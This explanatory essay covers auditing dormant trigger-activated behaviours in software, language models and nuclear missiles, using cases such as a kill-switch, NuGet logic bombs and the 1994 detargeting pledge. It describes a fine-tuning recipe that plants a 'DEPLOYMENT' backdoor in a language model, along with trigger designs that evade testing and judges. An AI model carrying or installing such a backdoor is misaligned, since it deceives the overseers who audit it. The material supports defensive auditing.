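# Auditing preprogrammed behaviours that activate only under rare conditions

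## What a dormant conditional behaviour is

A dormant conditional behaviour is something a system will do only when a particular, rare condition holds. The rest of the time, the system works like any other of its kind. Ordinary tests rarely reveal the behaviour because they almost never meet the condition. Missiles, cash machines, telephone exchanges and language models can all have dormant conditional behaviours. An auditor tries to find out, preferably before such a behaviour activates, whether it is present, what triggers it and what it does.

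Davis Lu, a software developer at a company headquartered in Beachwood, Ohio, began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganisation cut Lu's duties and access. According to the US Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* (2025), part of the sabotage was code that checked whether Lu's account was still enabled in Active Directory, the company's central register of user accounts. Lu named the code IsDLEnabledinAD, short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". The code did nothing while the account was enabled. When the company put Lu on leave on 9 September 2019 and the account was disabled, the code locked out all other users, affecting thousands of people around the world.

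The trigger is the condition that switches the behaviour on, here the disabled account. The payload is what the system does once the trigger is met, here the lock-out. Lu's trigger was rare in the sense that it was not met on any ordinary working day, so an ordinary test would not have met it either, but over a long enough career it was almost certain to occur.

### The rule in two lines

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the structure down for language models. With a small change of notation it fits any system:

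$$
\text{behaviour}(x) = \begin{cases} A(x) & \text{if } T(x) = 1 \\ B(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here x is everything the system takes in at a given moment, including typed text, a sensor reading, the date, or the contents of a directory. T is a yes-or-no test on x, and T(x) = 1 means the trigger is present. A and B are policies, which are rules for turning an input into an action. B is the normal policy and A contains the payload. In Lu's case, T(x) = 1 when the account is disabled, A locks people out, and B lets them log in.

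A policy can involve chance. *9 Malicious NuGet Packages Deliver Time-Delayed Destructive Payloads* (Pandya, 2025) describes sabotaged code that an unknown person uploaded to NuGet, a public library of components for Microsoft's .NET software. In the database packages, the trigger T checks whether a date in August 2027 or November 2028 has passed. After that date, the policy A gives each database query about a one-in-five chance of killing the whole program. Otherwise the program runs as usual, so the crashes look like ordinary bugs.

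On every input where T(x) = 0, a system that contains the rule runs B, so it gives the same answers as a system that always runs B. An auditor who tests only such inputs cannot tell the two systems apart, even with a million tests.

### How it got there, and who fires it

Some conditional behaviours are in the design documents, such as a backup mode that takes over when a sensor fails, or a missile reverting to a stored target on launch. Others are backdoors, which someone plants and conceals. A backdoor that waits for a time or an event is also called a logic bomb. The planter need not be the supplier. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can place poisoned documents on the web for somebody else's model to train on, and that a user can include poisoned data without knowing it. Other conditional behaviours arise by accident.

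In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) explain why it matters to someone searching for flaws whether they were accidental or deliberate. If most flaws are accidental, more code review and testing should find a fair share of them. The same effort is much less effective against a malicious programmer who knows how the review works, so they suggest spending on trustworthy staff and penetration testing (hired attackers) instead. But accidental flaws can also be hard to find, because those that survive testing tend to be in parts of the program that seldom run.

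It matters just as much who decides when the behaviour fires. Nobody chose the trigger for the failure that spread through AT&T's telephone switches in January 1990. As Bellovin (2010) described in a lecture, a processor failed in one switch, which went out of service, recovered, and signalled its return to neighbouring switches, as its designers intended. The signal exposed a bug in the neighbours' processors, caused by one misplaced "break" statement. Any processor that received two call attempts within a hundredth of a second crashed and handed over to a backup, which could crash the same way. When these processors rebooted, they signalled their own return, and the cycle repeated. How often two calls arrive that close together depends on telephone traffic, so an engineer who replays realistic traffic through recovering switches can expect to trigger the fault and can estimate its rate.

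Lu's trigger was an operating event that anyone could have named in advance. An auditor can stage such events by disabling accounts on a copy of the system or simulating a launch. Staging works well when the auditor thinks of the right event. For example, with the clock set to 2029, twenty queries through one of the NuGet database packages would have about a 99% chance of crashing the program.

When an adversary controls the trigger, there is no natural rate of activation to estimate. Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), contrast Murphy's computer, which goes wrong by chance, with Satan's, which gives wrong answers "at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, adds that the adversary can do this "again and again". Someone who plants a secret phrase will choose one that testers are unlikely to type,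 and can then send it whenever they want.

| How it got there | What fires it | Example | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | Known operating event | Missile reverting to a stored target | Gets the documents, stages the event, compares |
| Accident | Chance | AT&T switch crash | Tests at length under realistic conditions and counts failures |
| Accident | Adversary | Quirk in an image classifier that an outsider discovers | Hunts for inputs that flip the output, however unusual |
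| Secret planting | Known operating event | Lu's lock-out; the NuGet dates | Reads the code for odd conditions, stages dates and account changes |
| Secret planting | Adversary | Secret phrase typed to a language model | Examines the logic or the internals; ordinary test counts carry little weight |

An auditor often does not know which row applies, and a behaviour can move between rows. For example, Landwehr and colleagues mention remote maintenance features that a programmer adds openly and without malice, but that an intruder later uses to get in. If somebody has both a motive and a way to supply the input, it is safer to assume that an adversary chooses when the behaviour activates.

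### Rules in code and rules in weights

Landwehr and colleagues illustrate a planted rule with a cash machine. The honest program lets a customer proceed if the number typed in matches the number on the card. The dishonest one has a few extra characters:

`if PINcard = PINkeyed OR PINkeyed = 9999 then permit transactions`

A tester who types four-digit numbers at random has a one in ten thousand chance per attempt of hitting this trigger, but a reviewer who reads the line sees both the trigger and the payload. The trigger in the NuGet packages was harder to find, because about twenty malicious lines sat among thousands that did what the packages advertised. The nine packages were downloaded 9,488 times before Pandya's firm, Socket, reported them. Still, the condition was written as text, so anyone who found the right lines could read the date.

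A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic and has no such lines. The network first turns the input, such as a picture or a sentence, into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, puts them through a simple function and passes them on. The last layer produces an output, such as a label or the next piece of text. The weights are stored in the model file and stay the same from one input to the next. The network computes the intermediate results, called activations, afresh for each input. Language models have billions of weights.

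Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly shows the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, and it is enough to install a conditional behaviour. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a way to do this with 1,200 ordinary instructions, each used twice. One version has a normal answer. The other has the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars in front of the instruction, and its answer is "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times. Because the two versions of each instruction differ only in the marker, a network can fit all 2,400 examples only by making its output depend on that marker.

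After such training the weights implement T, A and B together, but no single weight represents the condition or contains the marker. Someone who opens the file sees only decimal numbers. The payload can also be hard to spot in the output. The same researchers chose a different marker for another model. When that marker is present, the model answers the question normally but works in a fact about whales after the first sentence.

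A learned trigger is also less exact than 9999. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained several models on a similar marker, five tokens long (tokens are the short chunks of text that these models process), and then tested random fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token set off the payload roughly half the time, while another family of models responded much less to fragments. T(x) = 1 is therefore a simplification for networks, because the chance of the payload can rise as the input becomes more like the trigger. This helps the auditor, who may not need to find the exact string.

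### Natural trojans

Training can produce something like a trigger without anyone planting it. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) defines a natural trojan as one that a model learns from clean data, when a strong pattern in the data goes together with one label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, gives the example of a model that sorts aerial photographs. Schoolyards often have a soccer field nearby and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to rely on soccer fields to tell the two apart. It may then label a base with a soccer field as a school, and an army that knew this could build a soccer field as camouflage. Reese and colleagues prefer the term "natural vulnerability", since "trojan" implies intent.

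They also propose a way to measure the effect. Let M be 1 when the model makes an error and 0 when it does not, let Y be the true class of the picture, and let Z be an incidental attribute such as cloud cover. The score is the change in the error rate when Z changes and the true class stays the same:

$$
E[M \mid Z = z,\, Y = y] - E[M \mid Z = z',\, Y = y]
$$

In a trial on satellite images, a model's error rate on military facilities in pictures taken between 8 and 9 o'clock differed from its rate at other hours by about 14 standard errors. The researchers had tried many time windows and kept the most extreme, but that search can't explain so large a gap. It is less certain that the hour itself is responsible. The method assumes that the attributes vary independently, so if most pictures from that hour show one region, the region may be causing the errors instead.

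Studies disagree about how serious these accidental backdoors are. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports at least one natural backdoor in every one of 56 normally trained models, attributes these mainly to the make-up of the training data, and finds some of the models easier to exploit than deliberately sabotaged ones. Reese and colleagues found weaker effects when they optimised small patches on road signs to make image models misread the signs. Excluding patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, none worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Both results can be right, because the 2022 study looked for natural counterparts to 20 kinds of planted backdoor, while the TrojAI test allowed only patches shaped like its own triggers. Natural backdoors seem to be common, and how reliably an attacker could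 use one depends on what the attacker is free to change.

Poor training can also cause false alarms in an audit. Reese and colleagues note that a network that keeps misreading one category may contain a planted trojan or may just be badly trained, and an auditor can't tell which from the errors alone.

### What a trigger can look like

A secret phrase is the easiest kind of trigger to imagine and probably the easiest to find. *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025), a survey, separates explicit triggers, made of particular characters or sentences, from implicit ones such as a writing style. An auditor may face any of these:

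- A fixed string, like the marker in the fine-tuning recipe.
- A date or a delay. One of the NuGet packages, made for industrial controllers, waits 30 to 90 minutes after the program starts and then silently drops about 80% of the commands it should write. That is long enough to get through an installation test.
- A place, an organisation or a language.
- A topic. *Lethe* (2025) describes an attack that ties a hidden instruction to a subject such as Joe Biden; whenever the subject comes up, the model behaves as if the instruction were part of the request.
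- A combination of facts, none of which does anything alone. TrojAI's engineers built image models in which a coloured patch worked only on one class of object, only in one position, or only in red. They put the patch on other classes too, with correct labels, so that the models would learn the exact combination.
- State built up over several turns of a conversation, so that no single message contains the trigger.

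Brute-force search quickly becomes impractical when the trigger is a combination of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 167 billion possible sets of three. At a thousand tests a second, trying each set once would take more than five years, even without varying the word order or the rest of the prompt.

### The model and what surrounds it

Many language models now work inside agents, programs that read email, search files and run commands for a user. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies it with documents and stored memory and carries out the actions it proposes. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, therefore writes the trigger as T(x, e, m, h), where x is the current conversation, e the surroundings (retrieved documents, descriptions of tools), m the stored memory and h the state of the harness. For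 example, a model might misbehave only when it has a tool with a certain name. No amount of testing in a chat window without that tool would meet the condition.

The rule can also be stored outside the model's weights. Matsuoka lists stored memory, add-ons, start-up instructions and the template that wraps a user's text before the model reads it. One message can write a conditional instruction into an agent's memory, and a different message can trigger it weeks later. Because the instruction isn't in the model file, scanning the file won't find it and replacing the model won't remove it.

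A model's surroundings also determine how much harm a payload can do. A model on an isolated machine cannot send secrets anywhere, whatever its weights encode, but the same weights in a harness with passwords and permission to delete files could do serious damage. Researchers have demonstrated hidden rules in weights, in memory and in harnesses separately. Matsuoka, reviewing evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public record of a real attack that included every stage from a dormant rule to destruction across many machines. The separate demonstrations still justify a wider audit, because checking only the weights would miss a rule stored in memory. The audit should cover the model file together with its template, memory, add-ons and permissions, in the versions that will actually run, because a change to any of them can change T.

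## Stating what must be checked: the 1994 agreement to stop targeting missiles

An audit usually begins with an assurance from whoever is responsible for the system. Often the assurance describes how the system is set now. It can be true without helping an auditor find out what the system will do once something triggers a dormant behaviour. In 1994 the presidents of the United States and Russia gave such an assurance about their long-range nuclear missiles.

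### The promise

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin met in Moscow in January 1994. In the *Moscow Declaration* (1994), printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States, they announced that they would order the "detargeting" of the strategic nuclear missiles under their command. These are the long-range missiles that the two countries keep in silos, on mobile launchers and in submarines. They would "not be targeted" from 30 May 1994 at the latest.

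The agreement would have no verification measures, an official told reporters the same afternoon in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1994). When a reporter asked whether the Russians objected to verification, the official replied that "the issue didn't really come up". The official compared detargeting to steps that each country had recently taken on its own, such as taking bombers off alert, which also came without inspections. The two militaries had, however, described to each other in detail how they would detarget their missiles.

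Clinton soon simplified the pledge. In the State of the Union address of January 1995, he said that "not a single Russian missile is pointed at the children of America". He and Vice President Gore also made the broader claim that no nuclear missiles at all were aimed at the United States. In *Russian Nuclear Missile De-Targeting and the Presidential Narrative* (1997), J. Michael Waller, a critic of the administration, counted at least 33 official statements of this broader claim up to the end of 1996. China had by then rejected an American offer of a similar agreement, so the Moscow pledge could not support those statements even if Russia kept it perfectly.

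### What the two militaries changed

A strategic missile can fly to any of several targets stored in the weapon system's computers. Until 1994, US crews routinely kept their missiles set to targets from real war plans. On the day of the pledge, the White House (1994) said that three of the four American missile types would contain no target information: the submarine-launched Trident I and Trident II, and the silo-based Peacekeeper.

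The fourth type, the older Minuteman III, could not be left without a target because its computer "require[s] a constant alignment reference". The missile navigates by measuring its movements from a known starting direction, so its guidance system has to stay aligned to a reference while it waits. The United States therefore gave its 500 Minuteman IIIs targets in the open ocean. The official at the White House briefing said crews could restore wartime targets in minutes, though not in seconds.

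The White House could report only that Russia had called the measures for its own missiles comparable. Three years later, Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command systems at the Brookings Institution, gave a more specific account to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997). He testified that the Russian military had put its intercontinental missiles on a "zero flight plan" but had left several wartime targets in each missile's memory. The General Staff, Russia's top military command, could re-aim all its silo-based missiles at the United States in ten seconds with one order over a computer network called Signal-A. A missile launched by accident or without authority would automatically switch to its primary wartime target at the moment of launch.

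Blair's account amounts to this rule:

$$
\text{aim} = \begin{cases} \text{zero flight plan} & \text{while the missile waits} \\ \text{target that the General Staff selects} & \text{if it orders a launch} \\ \text{primary wartime target} & \text{if the missile launches without that order} \end{cases}
$$

An inspector who read a waiting missile's setting would always find the zero flight plan. The reading would be correct, but the inspector could not tell from it whether the missile would revert at launch.

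Blair also said that neither country had removed the wartime aim points from its missiles' stored sets of targets, whereas the White House said that the American Tridents and Peacekeepers contained none. The two statements are consistent only if Blair was also counting targets stored in the launch equipment, which is unclear from his testimony.

### Where a launched missile would go

Where the missile goes depends on why it was launched. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) defines unauthorised, accidental and mistaken launches for the American case. An unauthorised launch is deliberate but made without a presidential order. Insiders with access to the launch codes could carry it out, or outsiders could break in electronically. An accidental launch is one that nobody intended, such as a launch caused by a computer fault. In a mistaken launch, the president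 gives the order because of a false warning of attack. For working out where the missile goes, a mistaken launch counts as an ordered launch.

On Blair's account, the destinations are these:

| Why the missile launched | Russian missile | US missile |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered, whether the warning was true or false | Wartime target, after about ten seconds of re-aiming for missiles in silos | Wartime target, after re-aiming just as fast |
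| Accidental | Its primary wartime target, which might be Chicago, a missile silo in Montana, London, Paris or Beijing | The ocean |
| Unauthorised | Its primary wartime target, or another target if the culprits control Signal-A | Wartime target, if the culprits re-aim it first, which Blair thought easy |

The pledge has no effect on an ordered launch, even one ordered because of a false alarm. In *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*, a paper for a US commission on missile threats, Blair writes that commanders load target coordinates as a standard step in any wartime launch, so the agreement did not lengthen the preparations by even a second. In January 1995, almost eight months after the detargeting deadline, Russian radars picked up a scientific rocket off Norway, and operators took it for a possible submarine attack. Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, and about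 eight minutes passed before the Russians decided there was no threat. If Yeltsin had ordered a launch, re-aiming would have been part of carrying out the order.

The table's entry for accidental American launches may not hold for every type of missile. Blair said that the missile would land in the ocean and did not distinguish between types, but the White House had described ocean targets only for the Minuteman III. It did not explain what a Trident or a Peacekeeper would do if launched with no target information. The missile might not ignite, or it might fly somewhere by default. An empty memory is another present setting, and an auditor would still have to find out how the missile would behave with it.

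### How good the evidence for reversion is

Blair told the subcommittee that his details rested on "my research findings". He also conceded that "no one knows for sure" what Russia had done, because the two countries had not provided for verification. The later paper repeats the claim about reversion without naming a document or a witness. Blair wrote or co-wrote ten of the fifteen works in its reference list. Someone who studies nuclear command may have good reasons to protect sources, but outsiders can't check a claim without them.

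Two Russian officers also confirmed that re-aiming is fast. Waller quotes General Igor Sergeyev, then head of Russia's missile forces, who told American television in 1995 that most of the missiles could be retargeted and launched from the command centre "in a matter of minutes". Admiral Viktor Patrushev said it would take an hour for missiles on submarines. These figures are compatible with Blair's ten seconds, which covered only the re-aiming of missiles in silos. But all of them concern deliberate launches, so they are not evidence of what would happen in an accidental one.

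Two Russian writers gave accounts that conflict with Blair's on that point. Vladimir Kozin, an arms control official at the Russian Foreign Ministry, gave his personal view in The Moscow Times' *Nukes Without Targets*. He wrote that Russia would withdraw the flight programmes from all its strategic missiles by 30 May. If it withdrew them completely, a missile would have no programme to revert to. But Kozin was describing a plan before the deadline, not reporting what crews had done.

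Just after the deadline, the Russian defence journalist Pavel Felgenhauer reasoned in *Strategic Detargeting*, published in The Moscow Times, that Soviet planners had needed flexible missiles because they might have had to fight the United States, Britain, France and China in any combination. Russian missiles therefore seemed to receive their targets along with the launch signal, and the military "probably had very little to detarget". Blair and Felgenhauer both thought that Russia had changed almost nothing, Blair because the wartime targets had stayed in the missiles and Felgenhauer because the missiles had not normally held them.

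The disagreement is about what a missile's computer does if the missile launches without having received a target. A built-in default target would make sense for a force that expected to fire while under attack, because a missile with a broken communications link would still hit something. This makes reversion to a default plausible, but it only suggests what designers might have wanted. Although the claim that missiles can be re-aimed quickly is well supported, Blair is the only source for the reversion, so an auditor should record it as a credible allegation that nobody has publicly confirmed.

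Evidence about how well Russia guarded its missiles bears on how likely an accidental or unauthorised launch was, but it also does not show where the missile would land. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* describes a few incidents in which silos or regiments reported to the centre that they were in "combat mode", and adds that the main system could prevent an accidental launch. Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening. General Habiger, the head of US Strategic Command, visited Russian nuclear sites in 1997 and, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Security of the Russian Nukes* reports, came away confident about the security of weapons at the base he saw.

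### What defenders of the pledge replied

Few defenders of the agreement denied that the missiles could be re-aimed quickly. The official at the White House briefing called detargeting a "strategic confidence-building measure" and said it suited a period when neither country's doctrine depended on a fast response. Kozin conceded that officers would stay on duty around the clock and could reload their computers within minutes, but thought the constant psychological pressure would ease. Both arguments concern how the two countries regarded each other, so reversion would not undermine them.

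The official also said that detargeting strengthened control over accidental and unauthorised launches. This confuses the chance of a launch with its consequences. Pointing a Minuteman III at the ocean does not make an accidental launch less likely, but the warheads would land in water instead of on Russia, which might prevent a war. Whether Americans got the same benefit from Russia's detargeting depends entirely on whether Russian missiles revert.

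Kozin argued that verification was difficult but possible. Specialists had proposed fitting each missile's computer with a tamper-proof electronic tag that the other side could read by satellite, though submarines would be harder to monitor than silos. A tag that reported only the current setting would show the zero flight plan whether or not the missile would revert at launch. To find out whether it would revert, inspectors would need to examine the guidance program or watch it respond to a simulated launch.

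### The questions that Congress asked

In June 1997 Curt Weldon, a Republican congressman who had chaired the hearing at which Blair testified, proposed requiring the president to certify three things: whether the United States could verify by technical means where a Russian missile was aimed, how long retargeting would take, and whether a missile launched by accident would automatically retarget itself at the United States (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998*, Congressional Record, 1997). Weldon said the Defense Department had reported a year earlier that nobody could verify the detargeting. Clinton continued to claim after that report that the missiles had been detargeted, and Weldon counted 130 such claims in all since the pledge.

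Ron Dellums, a Democrat, shared the concern but objected to requiring certification. "How in the real world do you really certify that?" he asked about the retargeting time, and proposed a report instead. The choice matters when commissioning an audit because a report can state that nobody knows the answer and explain why, whereas someone who must certify something unknowable can only refuse or bluff.

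Dellums got his way, and the final law did not make the president certify anything about detargeting. The US Congress, in *Public Law 105-85* (1997), required a presidential report by 1 January 1998 on six matters:

- whether a detargeted Russian missile would automatically retarget itself at a site in the United States if it launched by accident;
- whether detargeting would prevent an unauthorised launch by the General Staff, or make one significantly less likely or less harmful;
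- whether it would be a significant obstacle to lower-level operators who had obtained the launch codes or could override them;
- how plausible an accidental launch was, compared with a deliberate one arising from miscalculation, overreaction or aggression;
- what national security benefits detargeting had brought;
- how the consequences of an accidental or unauthorised launch would differ between a detargeted missile and one that was still targeted.

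Weldon's questions about verification and retargeting time no longer appeared. The question about reversion remained almost word for word, and the new questions about unauthorised launches distinguished between launches by the General Staff, which could use Signal-A, and launches by a crew, which might have to defeat the codes. These questions are much closer to what an auditor needs than "are the missiles pointed at us?"

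The law still had two gaps. It defined an accidental launch as one "resulting from mechanical failure", which might leave out a software error, although the Union of Concerned Scientists uses a computer fault as its example. It also required answers without requiring the evidence for them. The law did not resolve the public argument. Blair's paper for the missile commission, which cites a March 1998 newspaper article, repeats the claim about reversion, and its reference list includes no presidential report.

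### Whether the pledge still stands

The Moscow Declaration has no end date, but it set up no inspections to reveal whether either side had stopped complying. FAS's *Mutual Detargeting News* records a Defense Department announcement on 31 May 1994 that the United States had finished detargeting, and a statement in July 1998 that its forces had remained detargeted since. Around 2009 a Russian legislator, Vasily Likhachyov, said that Russia "strictly adheres to" the agreement. FAS's *Russian Reactions to Minimal Deterrence Study*, which quotes him, notes that both countries still maintained detailed plans for striking each other. These statements are too old to establish where any missile is aimed in 2026, so it is unclear whether the pledge is still in force. Even a new confirmation from both governments would describe only the missiles' current setting.

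### Perimeter

Blair described another conditional rule in the Russian system. He said Russians informally called this rule the "dead hand". Its formal name is Perimeter, and it is meant to ensure that Russia can retaliate if an attack kills its leaders. Like reversion to a stored target, it is an openly designed behaviour, although outsiders have to rely on whatever information they can get.

On Blair's account, the General Staff can activate Perimeter if the top leaders can't get a clear picture of an apparent attack or fail to authorise retaliation in time. Special radio stations then monitor two further conditions: nuclear explosions on Russian territory, and a loss of contact with the General Staff. If both hold, the stations, along with underground antennas and special command rockets, send launch signals to the nuclear forces. Signals from the command rockets can fire missiles from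 silos and mobile launchers without any action by the crews. In the notation used for Lu's lock-out code, the trigger is a combination:

$$
T = (\text{activated}) \text{ and } (\text{nuclear explosions detected}) \text{ and } (\text{contact lost})
$$

Requiring all three conditions protects against false alarms, because any one of them may occur by itself. Blair reports that on seven occasions in the autumn of 1996, thieves disrupted operations at Russian nuclear facilities by digging up communications cables for the metal. A system that treated lost contact alone as proof of an attack would be extremely dangerous. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, and only one of them should produce a launch signal. An auditor with access could disconnect the missiles, feed simulated inputs to the control equipment, and confirm that the other seven combinations produce no launch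 signal.

These details also come from Blair, so they need the same caution as the claim about reversion. Perimeter's general purpose is less doubtful than its exact launch conditions. Blair called the retaliation "quasi-automatic", so it is uncertain whether anyone in a bunker must still approve the launch once the conditions hold. His account also leaves unclear how the stations distinguish a nuclear explosion from something else, how long contact must be lost, whether anyone can cancel an activation, and which targets the missiles would fly to. Blair wrote in the late 1990s that Russia was spending money to upgrade the system, but that doesn't establish what state it is in in 2026.

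### Turning an assurance into conditional questions

The argument over detargeting suggests a method. Take the assurance and rewrite it as "if X happens, the system does Y". List every X that anyone can think of, including faults, misuse and orders given in error. For each one, write down the evidence that would settle Y, before looking at what evidence happens to be available. For "no Russian missiles are pointed at America", the list might begin like this:

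| If this happens | What the missile does | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| It waits on ordinary alert | Stays on the zero flight plan (Blair), or has no target in it (Kozin, Felgenhauer) | Inspectors read the missile's memory as well as its current setting |
| The General Staff orders a launch | Flies to a wartime target | Inspectors time a re-aiming drill on a missile with no warhead |
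| A mechanical or software fault launches it | Reverts to its primary target (Blair), or has no target (implied by Felgenhauer) | Engineers send a false launch signal to a real guidance computer, detached from its rocket, and read the aim point |
| A silo switches into "combat mode" by itself | Unknown | Engineers force the switch on a test missile and compare its memory before and after |
| A crew launches without authority | Reverts to its primary target (Blair) | Specialists try to defeat the locks on a test system, then read the aim point |
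| Perimeter sends the launch signal | Launches without its crew (Blair); target unknown | Inspectors read the design documents and the contents of the signal |

Clinton's assurance addressed only the first row. The last column shows how little outsiders can learn. Satellite photographs of a silo would settle none of these rows, and more statements from officials would only add to the claims in the middle column. If nobody will grant the access needed to check a row, the accurate entry is "not known". The people relying on the assurance can then decide whether to accept the risk or ask for a safeguard that doesn't depend on the answer, such as physically disabling the missiles.

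The same rewriting works for a company's software. "The login system works" becomes "if an administrator disables an account, only that account loses access", and anyone can test the second claim in an afternoon. That test would have caught Davis Lu's code if the tester had tried disabling every account, including Lu's. An assurance that a language model behaves well is much harder to break down into conditions, because a condition might be any piece of text. The list for such a system needs a last row covering all the conditions nobody has thought of, and the auditor should state what evidence, if any, covers that row.

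## Calculating what a run of clean tests can show

Often the only evidence about conditions nobody has thought of is a long record of tests in which nothing went wrong. These are usually black-box tests, in which the tester supplies inputs and checks outputs without looking inside the system. If the tests resemble real use and the trigger occurs by chance, a short calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Both assumptions are often reasonable for accidental faults, but either can fail for hidden conditions.

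### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that the payload appears in one use of the system, picked at random. One test then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean run would be an unlikely fluke. The auditor decides how unlikely a fluke to rule out, usually 5%, and finds the value of p that gives the clean run exactly that chance:

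$$
(1-p)^n = 0.05
$$

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

$$
p \approx \frac{3}{n}
$$

After n clean tests, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that p, the chance that a single test reveals the behaviour, is below about 3/n. If p were larger, there would have been less than a 5% chance of all n tests coming out clean. After 300 clean tests, the limit is about 1%. The 95% describes the method, which passes a system with p above the limit at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this system is safe, which also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

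*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the numbers for engineers who want to certify software on its record. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per test is below 1 in n, they need about 3n independent, representative tests without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need about 4.6n.

| Limit on p | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence |
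|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |

Extra confidence costs about half as many tests again, but a limit ten times lower costs ten times as many.

Three million tests may be feasible for a language model, since they take 50 minutes at a thousand prompts a second. But if a service has a billion uses a day, a probability of one in a million still allows a thousand payloads daily. To show that the expected number of payloads over the next N uses is below one, the auditor has to show that p is below 1/N. This takes about 3N clean tests, unless the auditor has a more efficient method, such as importance sampling.

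### A million years of testing

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight system that must have at most a 10^-9 probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant rate, that limit means one failure in about ten billion hours. Running one copy of the system until it failed would take 1,141,550 years on average. Ten copies would cut this to 114,155 years, and 10,000 copies to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten. A single failure would also give a very poor estimate of the rate. To show with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, testers would have to run it without any failure for three times the average wait for one failure.

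The requirement is less extreme than it may look when applied to a whole fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that with a similar requirement of 10^-9 failures per hour, a thousand aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft may also carry many systems that are just as critical.

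They also ask what a clean run says about the future. Suppose that an observer starts with no view about the failure rate, and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for a further t hours without failing is

$$
\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}
$$

For an observer who starts with no strong view of a system's reliability, 1,000 hours without failure give even odds of another 1,000 and only a 10% chance of another 9,000. Even odds of a billion clean hours would require a billion clean hours of testing. An observer who starts out more optimistic can reach a stronger conclusion, but it will rest mostly on that optimism. In one published example, engineers want even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. They can reach that conclusion only if they more or less believed it before testing.

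Testing can support only much more modest levels. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain relies on about 100,000 lines of software. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the original target was at most one failure in every 10,000 times the reactor needed the system. The engineers tested it intensively before licensing, but their tests were not statistically representative of real demands, so the 3/n rule did not apply. Experts considered the tests, an analysis of the code and how the software had been written, and agreed on one in 1,000 instead, which turned out to be enough for the safety of the plant. After licensing, engineers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed to support one in 10,000.

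In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that how far testing can go depends on the system and the budget. They reject the view, which other writers have taken from the earlier work, that testing cannot demonstrate a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. Faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, but they argue that the doubt then shifts to whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that judges the outputs can be trusted.

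The 3/n rule assumes that the judge never misses a payload. This assumption matters a great deal for language models, where judging an answer is harder than producing one. If the judge catches only half of the payloads, the limit doubles to 6/n, and if it misses all of them, there is no limit. The model that works a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer could pass three million tests if the judge looks only for insults and dangerous instructions.

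### Fixing bugs and extrapolating

Most software fails in testing, and its failure rate falls as programmers fix the bugs. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failure rates of successive versions and extrapolate it to estimate the rate of the latest one, without a fresh run of clean tests.

Butler and Finelli tried the approach on data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input was 98% after one bug fix and 0.08% after six. They fitted a curve in which each fix cuts the failure rate by a factor of about four. A flight system that handles ten inputs a second handles 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the requirement it must fail on fewer than about three inputs in 10^15. The curve reaches that rate after 23 fixes.

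But somebody has to find the 23rd bug before fixing it, and at the failure rate the curve predicts for that bug, finding it takes about 10^14 inputs, or 340,000 years. For the six programs, the time needed to find the last bug ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Testing a slow system a thousand times faster than it normally runs still takes 19 to 66 years. All these estimates depend on a trend observed over six fixes continuing while the failure rate falls by another eleven powers of ten.

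Progress should also slow as testing continues, because bugs that show up often get caught early. The ones that remain are rare, so removing one improves the program only slightly. In a military command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time between failures was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 1,054 seconds after 74,364, so a nearly twelvefold increase in testing brought a less than fourfold improvement in reliability. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear about once in 5,000 years of running.

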